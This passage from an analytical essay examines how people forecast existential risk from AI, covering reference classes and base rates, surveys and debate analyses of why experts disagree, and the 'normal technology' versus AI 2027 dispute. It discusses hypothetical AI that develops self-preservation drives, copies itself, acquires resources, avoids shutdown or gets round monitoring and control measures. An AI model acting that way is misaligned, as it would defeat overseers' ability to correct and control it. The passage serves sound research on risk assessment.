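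Statisticians therefore often start with a prior, a probability that they assign before counting anything, and adjust it as the cases come in. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, written Beta(0.5, 0.5). It treats the unknown risk per invention as something between 0 and 1, with an average of one half and most of the weight near the two ends. After *n* inventions, of which *s* caused extinction, the average of the updated distribution is

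(*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

It is as if one had already seen half an extinction and half a survival before looking at the record. Since *s* is zero, the estimate is simply

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

The answer now depends entirely on *n*. To find *n*, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out every one that he could imagine causing something close to extinction. Counting them singly gives about 81 inventions and an estimate of 0.61%. Grouping them into distinct categories gives nine and an estimate of 5.0%. His third method estimates the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly threaten extinction and applies that share to the past, which gives about seven inventions and an estimate of 6.33%. The 3.94% in the table is a weighted average of the three estimates.

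So the same history, in which nothing went fatally wrong, gives 0.6% or 5% depending on whether one counts inventions or kinds of invention. If 81 inventions have been harmless and nine more are on the way, about as many as an average category contains, the same rule gives a chance of about 5.1% that at least one of the nine will be fatal. That is almost exactly the figure for a tenth category. The choice between the two counts depends on whether AI is one more invention or a whole new branch of technology, and the timeline of inventions does not show which it is.

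A similar problem arises when people divide time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Both use Laplace's rule, a relative of the formula above that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chief seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Her assistant treats it as ten trials of a year each and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They have the same data, but by choosing different trial lengths they unintentionally gave a quiet decade different prior probabilities, 1/2 for her and 1/11 for him.

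Sevilla and Erdil solve this with a rule that depends only on the ratio of the two periods. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing will happen in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), so both seismologists should say 1/2. The rule works because everyone agrees how many years are in a decade. Freitas-Groff's count can't be repaired this way because there is no agreed rate for converting inventions into categories.

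Davidson (2021) encountered the problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which estimates when AGI will arrive. If each calendar year of research since 1956 counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within the first ten years. The chance is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. All three figures are absurd, because the rule gives the first trial an even chance of success. Davidson instead chose a starting chance based on common sense and on classes such as "ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build", preferring a value between one in a thousand and one in a hundred per year. The length of a trial then matters little, but the result still depends on which classes one uses and how relevant one thinks they are. He warned that other people using his method would get other results.

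Freitas-Groff thinks his invention figure should perhaps serve as an upper limit, because it also starts from an even chance and ignores, for example, that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He calculates how high the risk per invention could be before a clean record would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring. With 81 inventions, the limit is 5.5%. With nine categories, it is about 40%, so the record rules out very little.

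### Adding up several classes

Someone who can't decide on one class may want to use several and weight them. Probability theory has a formula for this. If *D* stands for disaster,

P(*D*) = Σ P(*D* | class) × P(class).

The overall chance of disaster is calculated by multiplying the chance that AI belongs to each class by the chance of disaster if it does, then adding the results. This is valid only if AI belongs to exactly one of the classes.

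Freitas-Groff's classes do not meet this condition, and he does not claim that they do. Biological and nuclear weapons are inventions as well as known extinction threats. AGI will be an invention whatever else it turns out to be, so likening it to a species does not remove it from the class of inventions. His weights also express how plausible and informative each class seems to him, with the most weight on species and the next most on known threats, whereas P(class) is the probability that AI belongs to that class and not the others.

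In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existential risk from AI has no reference class. One could add a class for "unlike anything before", but it would have no base rate to look up. A missing base rate is sometimes easy to supply. Davidson reserved 10% to 20% of his starting weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, in which case the chance that it arrives is zero. There is no similarly obvious probability of danger from an AI that resembles nothing in the past.

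Dividing the cases more finely removes the overlap. Two yes-or-no questions, whether people made the thing and whether it has goals of its own, sort every past or future case into exactly one of four classes. Earlier inventions were made by people and had no goals of their own, while wild animals have goals of their own but were not made by people. The class that people worry about, things that people made and that have goals of their own, has hardly any past members.

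The nearest candidates are probably companies and governments, which people create but which can end up pursuing aims that none of their members chose. Freitas-Groff includes them as examples of superhuman intelligence and estimates that they control about 20% of resources on average, but he gives no extinction figure for them. He also doubts how well the comparison works, because it is hard to separate what an organisation owns from what its members own, and because people willingly hand resources to organisations but might not do so for AI.

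The base rates supply only the first factor in the formula, P(*D* | class). According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, the reference class problem led Hájek to argue that conditional probabilities are the basic ones, since a probability always depends on how the event is described. On that view, a forecaster can at best use history to estimate how dangerous AI would be if it were like an incoming species. The forecaster has to get P(class), the probability that AI is like one, from somewhere else.

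### What the label adds once the facts are known

An invented example can separate the label from the facts behind it. Ruth calls AI a tool, and Omar calls it a new species. They agree that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if advanced AI has goals of its own that people can't correct, and 0.5% otherwise. But Ruth puts the chance that AI will have such goals at 2%, and Omar puts it at 60%.

Either AI will have uncorrectable goals or it won't, so there is no overlap and no gap, and the formula applies.

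- Ruth: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.6% + 0.49%, or about 1.1%.
- Omar: 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 0.5% = 18% + 0.2%, or 18.2%.

Omar's forecast is about seventeen times as high as Ruth's, entirely because he uses 60% where she uses 2%. Neither calculation uses the words "tool" or "species". If Ruth started calling AI a species but kept her 2%, her forecast would still be 1.1%. The fact about goals screens off the label, so once the fact is known, the label adds nothing to the forecast, and P(*D* | goals, "species") = P(*D* | goals).

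This works because the example stipulates that Ruth and Omar agree on the 30%. In real disputes, the label may stand for more than goals. If Omar's "species" also implies a system that outperforms people at everything, while Ruth is picturing one about as capable as a good office worker, they are unlikely to agree on the 30%. We could then still learn something about their forecasts from their labels, until the list of conditions included capability and everything else they meant by those labels.

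Base rates can still help set the 30%. That figure applies only if AI has goals that people can't correct, so what happened when capable species arrived is a reasonable place to look. Suppose Ruth and Omar replace the 30% with Freitas-Groff's average of 6.69%. Ruth's forecast falls to 0.6% and Omar's to 4.2%. If they use his maximum of 67% instead, Ruth's forecast is 1.8% and Omar's is 40.4%. The base rate changes how much their disagreement affects their forecasts, and it may well change what they think is worth doing. But it gives Ruth no reason to revise her 2%, or Omar his 60%.

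### Can a class avoid the disputed question?

Whether a reference class builds in an answer to the disputed question depends on how the forecaster defines the class, but the third step of the argument implies that every class does.

Defining a class by its outcome makes the forecast circular. If the class is "things that replaced their makers", the base rate of replacement is 100%, and if it is "technologies that people feared for no good reason", the base rate of disaster is zero. Few people would do this openly, but some ordinary words imply an outcome. Ecologists usually call an introduced species invasive only if it spreads and does harm, so someone who compares AI to an invasive species has already assumed the harm. The bird studies that Freitas-Groff uses avoid this because they estimate the effect of each introduced mammal. For inventions, he tries to avoid it by asking which ones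 an observer at the time might reasonably have feared. But he has to judge this in hindsight, knowing that humanity survived them all.

A class defined by goals, such as "capable beings with aims of their own arriving among less capable ones", isn't circular, because the newcomers might have left everyone alone. But AI belongs to it only if AI will have aims of its own, which is what people like Ruth and Omar disagree about. Freitas-Groff also considers AI's goals when he judges his classes. He thinks the figure for known threats is probably too low for AGI, because killing every human by accident is hard, and something that pursues goals could do it more easily. He also thinks the species figure might be too high, because people may get to design AGI. Both adjustments are sensible, but they depend on what AI will be like rather than on the historical record.

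He has a good reply to this part of the argument, which is that the history of species can also test a theory. If control helps with almost any goal, as Hinton argues, that should hold for animals too, and we can check whether clever animals tend to wipe out others. This test doesn't require assuming that AI is like a species. The results are mixed. Humans caused many extinctions, but other primates, as far as he knows, caused none. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This is some evidence against a simple theory in which intelligence alone brings control. It is weaker evidence against a theory in which control comes only above some level of intelligence, since only one species may have passed that level. Applying either theory to AI also requires knowing whether AI will pursue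 goals the way animals do.

The third step fails for a class defined by a fact that everyone accepts. No one disputes that people make AI for use, so putting it in the class "things made by people for use" doesn't commit anyone to a view about its goals. Neither does putting it in the class "things that people have argued could cause human extinction", which is one of Freitas-Groff's reasons for looking at known threats. Yudkowsky and LeCun could both accept these classes without changing their views.

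But such classes give weak evidence about the question in dispute. Nearly all past inventions lacked goals of their own, so their record shows how dangerous inventions without goals are, which Ruth and Omar already agree about, but not how dangerous inventions with goals would be. Known threats such as asteroids and supernovae have no goals either. That class would also exclude AGI itself, because Freitas-Groff includes a threat only if someone has been able to estimate its chance from evidence.

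So a class can be neutral, but a neutral class gives a strong forecast only if AI resembles its members in whatever made them safe or dangerous. The third step is wrong about the class but right about that resemblance, which people do disagree about.

Someone who calls AI a tool could answer that the record of inventions is relevant to goals. None of the 81 threatening inventions had goals of its own, so by the same formula the chance that the next one will is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. That is lower than Ruth's 2% and requires no assumption about AI's goals. Karnofsky's argument from existing software has a similar form.

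A dam or a stick of dynamite cannot choose between actions, so it never had a chance of developing goals, but the calculation treats each earlier invention as if it had some chance and happened not to. If a school canteen has served 81 lunches without nuts and with no allergic reactions, the record shows that lunches without nuts are safe for allergic children, but not that lunches with nuts are. It is also some evidence that today's lunch has no nuts, provided the cook is still using the same sort of recipe. If the cook has started on a new cookbook, the 81 lunches are much weaker evidence, and the parents would do better to ask what is in today's.

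## Whether labels follow beliefs: a survey and an analysis of debates

Ruth and Omar, the invented forecasters of the last section, disagreed only about whether AI would have goals that people can't correct. Real people who call AI a tool or a species may disagree about much more, or they may hold the same beliefs and prefer different words. They may also have picked up the word first and let it shape what they believe. The argument against reference classes works only if the labels stand in for beliefs about AI, which researchers can check.

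If the argument is right, people who call AI a tool should also doubt that it will have dangerous goals or escape human control. Optimists and pessimists should mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do, and rarely about what to call it. Facts about AI should change their minds more than a new base rate does. Three pieces of research bear on this, though nobody designed them to test the argument.

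### A survey of AI researchers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using a language model to pick out the main objections and counterarguments.

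People who agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the first outlook "AI as a controllable tool" and the second "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

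This result is roughly what the argument predicts, but the survey's wording produced part of it. The tool statement combines the label with a belief about goals, so respondents could not accept one and reject the other. LeCun, who expects machines to pursue objectives that engineers choose, would have had trouble answering it. Field also describes the second group as seeing future AI as more like a species than a tool, but none of the nine statements mentions species.

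A better test would be to ask people for their label separately from their beliefs about goals, capability and control, then compare the forecasts of people who share those beliefs but use different labels. If the forecasts matched, knowing someone's label would not help predict their forecast once we knew their beliefs, as was the case with Ruth and Omar.

Field's averages for each profession are more informative. The table lists the statements by how far apart the safety researchers and the academics were.

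| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
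| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers and the academics nearly agree about whether AI will develop drives of its own, and they are only half a point apart on the tool statement. They are much further apart on whether we can always turn AI off and on whether existing methods can produce AGI, and therefore on how soon the issue will matter.

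That fits poorly with a version of the argument in which "tool" is mainly a claim about goals. The industry responses fit it even less well, because people from industry leaned slightly, on average, towards the tool statement and also towards the emergence of drives, which comes close to contradicting it. They may have had different systems in mind for the two statements, since the one about drives concerns only "sufficiently advanced" AI.

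The safety group probably had about seven members, since all its averages are multiples of one-seventh. One member moving a single point on the scale would change the average by 0.14. A couple of different answers could erase the gap on the tool statement, but not the gap on turning AI off. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, and those who did may be unusually interested in the subject. The survey therefore gives some evidence that certain beliefs about AI tend to occur together, but it is a poor guide to how common each combination is.

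### What podcast guests disagree about

Survey respondents react to statements written by someone else, whereas Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how people explain their own views at length. They used episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews scientists and technologists, usually for two or three hours.

Language models did most of the reading. They summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split it into conclusions and the premises that supported them. Two models worked independently at each step, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. They also supplied any premise that an argument needed but the guest had not stated.

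Koçak and colleagues used the models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two speakers had never met. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. They then used the models to find the premises on which each pair conflicted, and to separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

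The last column gives the share of disagreements that each type of premise would cause if all premises were equally likely to cause one. We need this baseline to interpret the results. Guests mention a lot of facts, for example, so we would expect many disagreements about facts.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
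| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Forecasts and claims about cause and effect make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, well above their expected share. The 7,526 pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. But both types were still clearly overrepresented after Koçak and colleagues accounted for this.

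Definitions cause slightly fewer disagreements than expected, and few in total. If optimists and pessimists were only using words differently, we would expect definitions to cause far more. Koçak and colleagues ran the same analysis on whether AI companions are good for people, where the disagreement is partly about what counts as a genuine relationship. Definitions did cause more disagreements than expected there, which suggests the method can detect a dispute about words, though the sample was small and the difference may be chance.

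People can disagree about reference classes without appearing to argue about definitions. One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and that there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

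The models found three root disagreements between them. The first was about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was about cause and effect, whether many good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable. The third was about whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks from which nobody can recover.

That third question is about which reference class to use, since LeCun puts AI among past breakthroughs and Yampolskiy thinks it differs from them in the way that matters. The models classified the question as a disagreement about fact. Yampolskiy's argument also begins with a comparison, between controlling a superintelligence forever and building a perpetual motion machine. The models classified that premise as a definition but did not count it among the roots.

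So the 4% for definitions probably understates how often people disagree about what AI is like. The debate about jobs shows this more clearly. Its central question is whether AI will create new work to replace what it destroys, as earlier technologies did. Nearly half of its root disagreements were forecasts, against an expected 18.9%. Koçak and colleagues explain that the dispute over whether AI is like its predecessors is about what will happen. This supports the argument's claim that choosing a class involves taking a view of AI, but it also means their categories can't show how many disagreements began with a choice of class.

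The analysis of debates sums up the disagreement about existential risk as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that produces abilities and failures no one can foresee. The most common pessimistic explanation, given by twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. The most common optimistic one, given by ten, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. LeCun made a less common optimistic argument, that AI lacks the drives evolution gave to animals.

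"Design" is close to what people mean by a tool, and "emergence" covers much of what Hendrycks means by a species. This is the best evidence here that the labels summarise beliefs about how AI works. But Koçak and colleagues paired the optimistic and pessimistic explanations by hand, so the neat opposition between them partly reflects the researchers' own understanding of the debate.

Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty summaries, and both accepted 196 out of 200 without reservation. They did not check the later steps, in which the models identified conflicts between arguments and classified them by type. The percentages in the table depend on those steps, so we should not give much weight to differences of a few points. The podcast's guests are also a particular group. Many have a public position to defend, and the arguments they give may not be the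 ones that convinced them.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The project brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why.

The study included eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and all eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in an earlier forecasting tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

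The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Participants then debated on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

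Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. That person already thought the comparison with species was relevant, so a base rate could change how much they worried. We would expect the same of Omar, who could revise his 30% after reading about extinctions without changing his 60%.

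Stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations, so it doesn't show that people's views of AI are especially rigid. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Participants also proposed about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their forecasts. The crux expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

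Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would stay at about 0.2%, so the gap would grow. If they found nothing, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of their disagreement on average, weighting each result by how likely the two thought it was.

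That seems to count against the last step of the argument, which leaves the dispute to evidence about AI. But the 5% is an average that includes the likely case in which testers find nothing. If testers did find these abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%. An AI that influenced an election on its own would raise the median sceptic to 1.5%, and two separate events in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people would raise it to 1.3%. So evidence about AI could multiply the sceptics' estimates many times, but not bring them close to 20%. These figures are people's guesses in 2023 about how they would react, and some were unstable. When the concerned group spent an hour instead of ten minutes on the question about AIs killing people, their median answer changed from much more worried to less worried.

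The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people on more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

One question asked when, if ever, AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Most sceptics were evidently willing to compare AI with a dominant species if the date was four centuries away, which suggests that their scepticism did not come from rejecting the species label. They doubted that AI would soon be better than humans at everything that matters, including physical work.

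Rosenberg and colleagues name three other main disagreements, about how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Ruth and Omar disagree about the first. The sceptics pointed out that an AI could have any number of goals, few of which require getting rid of people. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach, much as Karnofsky had asked about mosquitoes. The concerned participants replied that AI might kill people as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources.

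Forecasts also depend on how well society would respond, which is a question about people. The argument's fourth step leaves this out, because it says that the parties disagree about what AI will want and what it will be able to do. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about a future system and still give different probabilities because one of them trusts governments to shut it down in time. The omission matters because three of the participants revised their forecasts in response to how governments and the public were reacting.

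### Does the label come first?

These studies show that labels and beliefs tend to go together, but not which comes first. Someone might call AI a tool because they expect it to have no goals, or they might expect that because they have always called it a tool. If the label comes first, people's beliefs partly reflect a habit of speech, and forecasts based on those beliefs are even less informative than the argument implies.

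Field ran a small experiment related to this question. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. The texts were a summary of the danger from AI by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses mostly on other technologies, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but Field could not show that the texts had caused this, and the changes were similar across very different texts.

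If several paragraphs by Russell hardly change an expert's mind, a single word probably won't either. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. And people who have worked on AI for years are the least likely to take their view from a metaphor. A label could matter much more to someone who has never thought about the question, such as a student or a politician who first hears about advanced AI as a "new species".

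A direct test would give such people the same description of an AI system's abilities, training and controls, but call the system a tool in one version and a species in the other. If their forecasts differed, the label would be influencing them beyond the facts described. The experimenter would have to write the description carefully, because readers will use the label to fill any gaps. If the text doesn't mention whether the system can refuse an order, for instance, "species" may suggest that it can. Readers would then be treating the word as information, which is sensible when somebody else has chosen it.

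Field's explanation is that many sceptics haven't come across the arguments. Among respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gain resources), 29% agreed with the tool statement, compared with 41% of the others. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The adversarial collaboration is a better test because its sceptics read the arguments and could summarise them well, and they still put the risk at about one in a thousand. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose them partly for their low forecasts, so they may have been harder to persuade than Field's academics.

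### How far to trust a long argument

People may also choose different reference classes because they disagree about how to reason, whatever they believe about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, and pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and rarely follows a theory.

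One concerned participant, whom they call Teshi, described how this affects the numbers. Sceptics tend to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. The concerned list what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those. Suppose each list has four items and each item has a 50% chance. The first method gives a 6% chance of extinction (0.5⁴). The second gives a 6% chance of survival, which is a 94% chance of extinction. The two groups can reach these results without disagreeing about the probability of any single step. They disagree about what happens if the steps on their list don't all occur, which can't be worked out from the list.

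The clearest evidence of this difference is how the participants reacted to a possible solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics had less room to lower their estimate, but they could still have halved it. It seems they didn't think they would learn much from a theoretical solution. They may also not have trusted the panel that would decide whether the solution counted, since the concerned group was to choose it.

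Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The concerned participants would lower their forecasts a good deal if prominent alignment researchers halved theirs, but the median sceptic's forecast would not change. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

Field compares this split with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who reason from problems that existing systems have, and philosophers, who are willing to consider very advanced systems in the abstract. The survey gives this some support, as its safety researchers knew the theoretical terms better than the other respondents did but were slightly less familiar with standard topics in machine learning.

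Koçak and colleagues could easily have missed this kind of difference, because their five types of premise describe claims about the world and do not include trust in long arguments. If a guest rejects a chain of reasoning because it has too many steps, the models would probably classify the disagreement as one about a forecast or about cause and effect. Some of the two-thirds of root disagreements in those categories may therefore come from different habits of reasoning.

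This complicates the argument's second step, that people choose a class because of what they take AI to be. A sceptic could use past inventions as her class just because she trusts a long record more than a clever argument, and she might do the same for any new technology. But the concerned participants also had a record, of large animals disappearing when humans arrived, and it didn't rest on a long chain of theory. Distrust of theory doesn't explain why the sceptics gave that record so little weight. To prefer the record of inventions, they would have had to think AI was more like an invention.

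## A dispute taken apart: "normal technology" against AI 2027

In April 2025 two groups published long accounts of where AI was heading. *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, within a few years. Two weeks later, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) classed AI with electricity and the internet, roughly as the sceptics in the last section would have. The two camps have since answered each other at length, debated in public and signed a joint statement, so there is an unusually good record of what they disagree about besides what to call AI.

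### What "normal" covers

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe how people should treat it. A reader can accept one of these claims without the others, since the description could be right about 2025 and the prediction wrong about 2035. When they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", the word "tool" combines a forecast that people can keep control with a value judgement that they should.

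Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, but they still expect it to transform the economy over decades. They offer this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. They also defend their prescription by arguing that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and published a guide there for readers who had misunderstood them. The core of the thesis is a claim about causes. They wrote that they had not divided technologies into normal and abnormal ones and then classed AI as normal. The thesis holds that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, some time after a company develops it, so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to shape the effects. It also holds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the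 system, so a better design would not remove them. In their view, anyone who shares this causal picture subscribes to the thesis.

So the people who chose the label say it is shorthand for something else, as the argument against reference classes would lead us to expect. But the guide also calls the framework a historically grounded default, and much of the evidence for slow deployment comes from earlier technologies. This is a better use of the past than deriving a base rate for catastrophe from it, because the hospitals, regulators and large firms that took decades to adopt computers now have to decide about AI. Their habits are relevant whatever goals AI turns out to have.

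The comparison with electricity rests on three claims. Innovations spread slowly through the economy, AI systems cannot learn high-stakes work faster than people let them practise it, and people can control AI systems without having solved alignment. If the first two are true, society has decades to adjust, as it had with electricity. The third is needed to show that people will still control the AI systems that exist at the end of those decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

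### The six disputed theses

The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its title continues the argument over labels, but the text disputes six specific theses. Each can be restated as a question that mentions neither tools nor species.

| Disputed thesis | The question without the labels |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | How long will organisations take to rely on a system that can already do the work? |
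| Progress has strict speed limits | How much real-world practice will AI need to learn a high-stakes job? |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | At which tasks can AI beat trained teams of people with good tools? |
| Control without alignment is enough | Can auditing and monitoring contain a system that tries to get round them? |
| Policymakers can set "speculative" risks apart and give them less weight | How should a government act on a danger whose probability nobody can measure? |
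| People need not prepare for distant risks | How much is it worth spending now on a danger that may be decades away? |

On the first question, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They argue that the main reason is safety. A sepsis predictor sold by the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

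The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors started using ChatGPT themselves without waiting for their hospitals to buy a sepsis tool. The two camps quote very different figures for doctors' use of AI, 76% and 12%, largely because one counts any use in clinical decisions and the other only second opinions on a diagnosis. Surveys can settle that difference. The more important part of the reply is that the *AI 2027* scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hardly at all on hospitals. AI companies already use their own newest models, and slow adoption in hospitals is no evidence about how fast those companies adopt AI.

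The second thesis rests on a contrast between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed testing on harder roads, which gave better data. But this took over two decades, because nobody could safely deploy cars that drove badly at scale. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in drug trials and economic policy.

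The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and that need may shrink. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may already have most of the skill. They steer correctly without instruction, though none of them could explain how, perhaps because evolution equipped them for something similar. If so, the teenager is a poor guide to how little practice a machine could manage with. This is a good objection, but it removes only one example. The AI Futures Project needs only that data efficiency can improve, and it gives no particular rate for that improvement.

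The AI Futures Project says this is also its biggest disagreement with the essay. It expects AI to start improving itself (recursive self-improvement) within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to make the essay's estimates of what AI cannot do "moot". Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, since its own model contains no sudden jumps, but argues that gradual change can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

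On superintelligence, the essay argues that intelligence is too vague to rank species by and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters instead. It makes the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no reason to assume today's best humans are at the limit of what is possible. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were at the limit of forecasting, but Philip Tetlock's superforecasters later beat them.

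Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point. They had always counted people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, rather than tying it to biology, so better AI improves both sides of the comparison. They also think enormous amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess. The exchange leaves a fairly precise disagreement about whether an AI working alone will beat a trained human team that also has AI, and one could test this by running the contest.

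The fourth thesis, control, depends on the second and third. The essay's example is phishing, where filters on incoming mail protect people better than restrictions on what anyone may write. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can be controlled without alignment and without a scientific breakthrough, and say that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project compares a superintelligence with a hostile intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still worry about whether their own employees work for the enemy. But the AI Futures Project grants that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stays as limited as the essay assumes. Much of this dispute would therefore disappear if the two camps agreed on how capable AI will become.

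### Two theses that are not about AI

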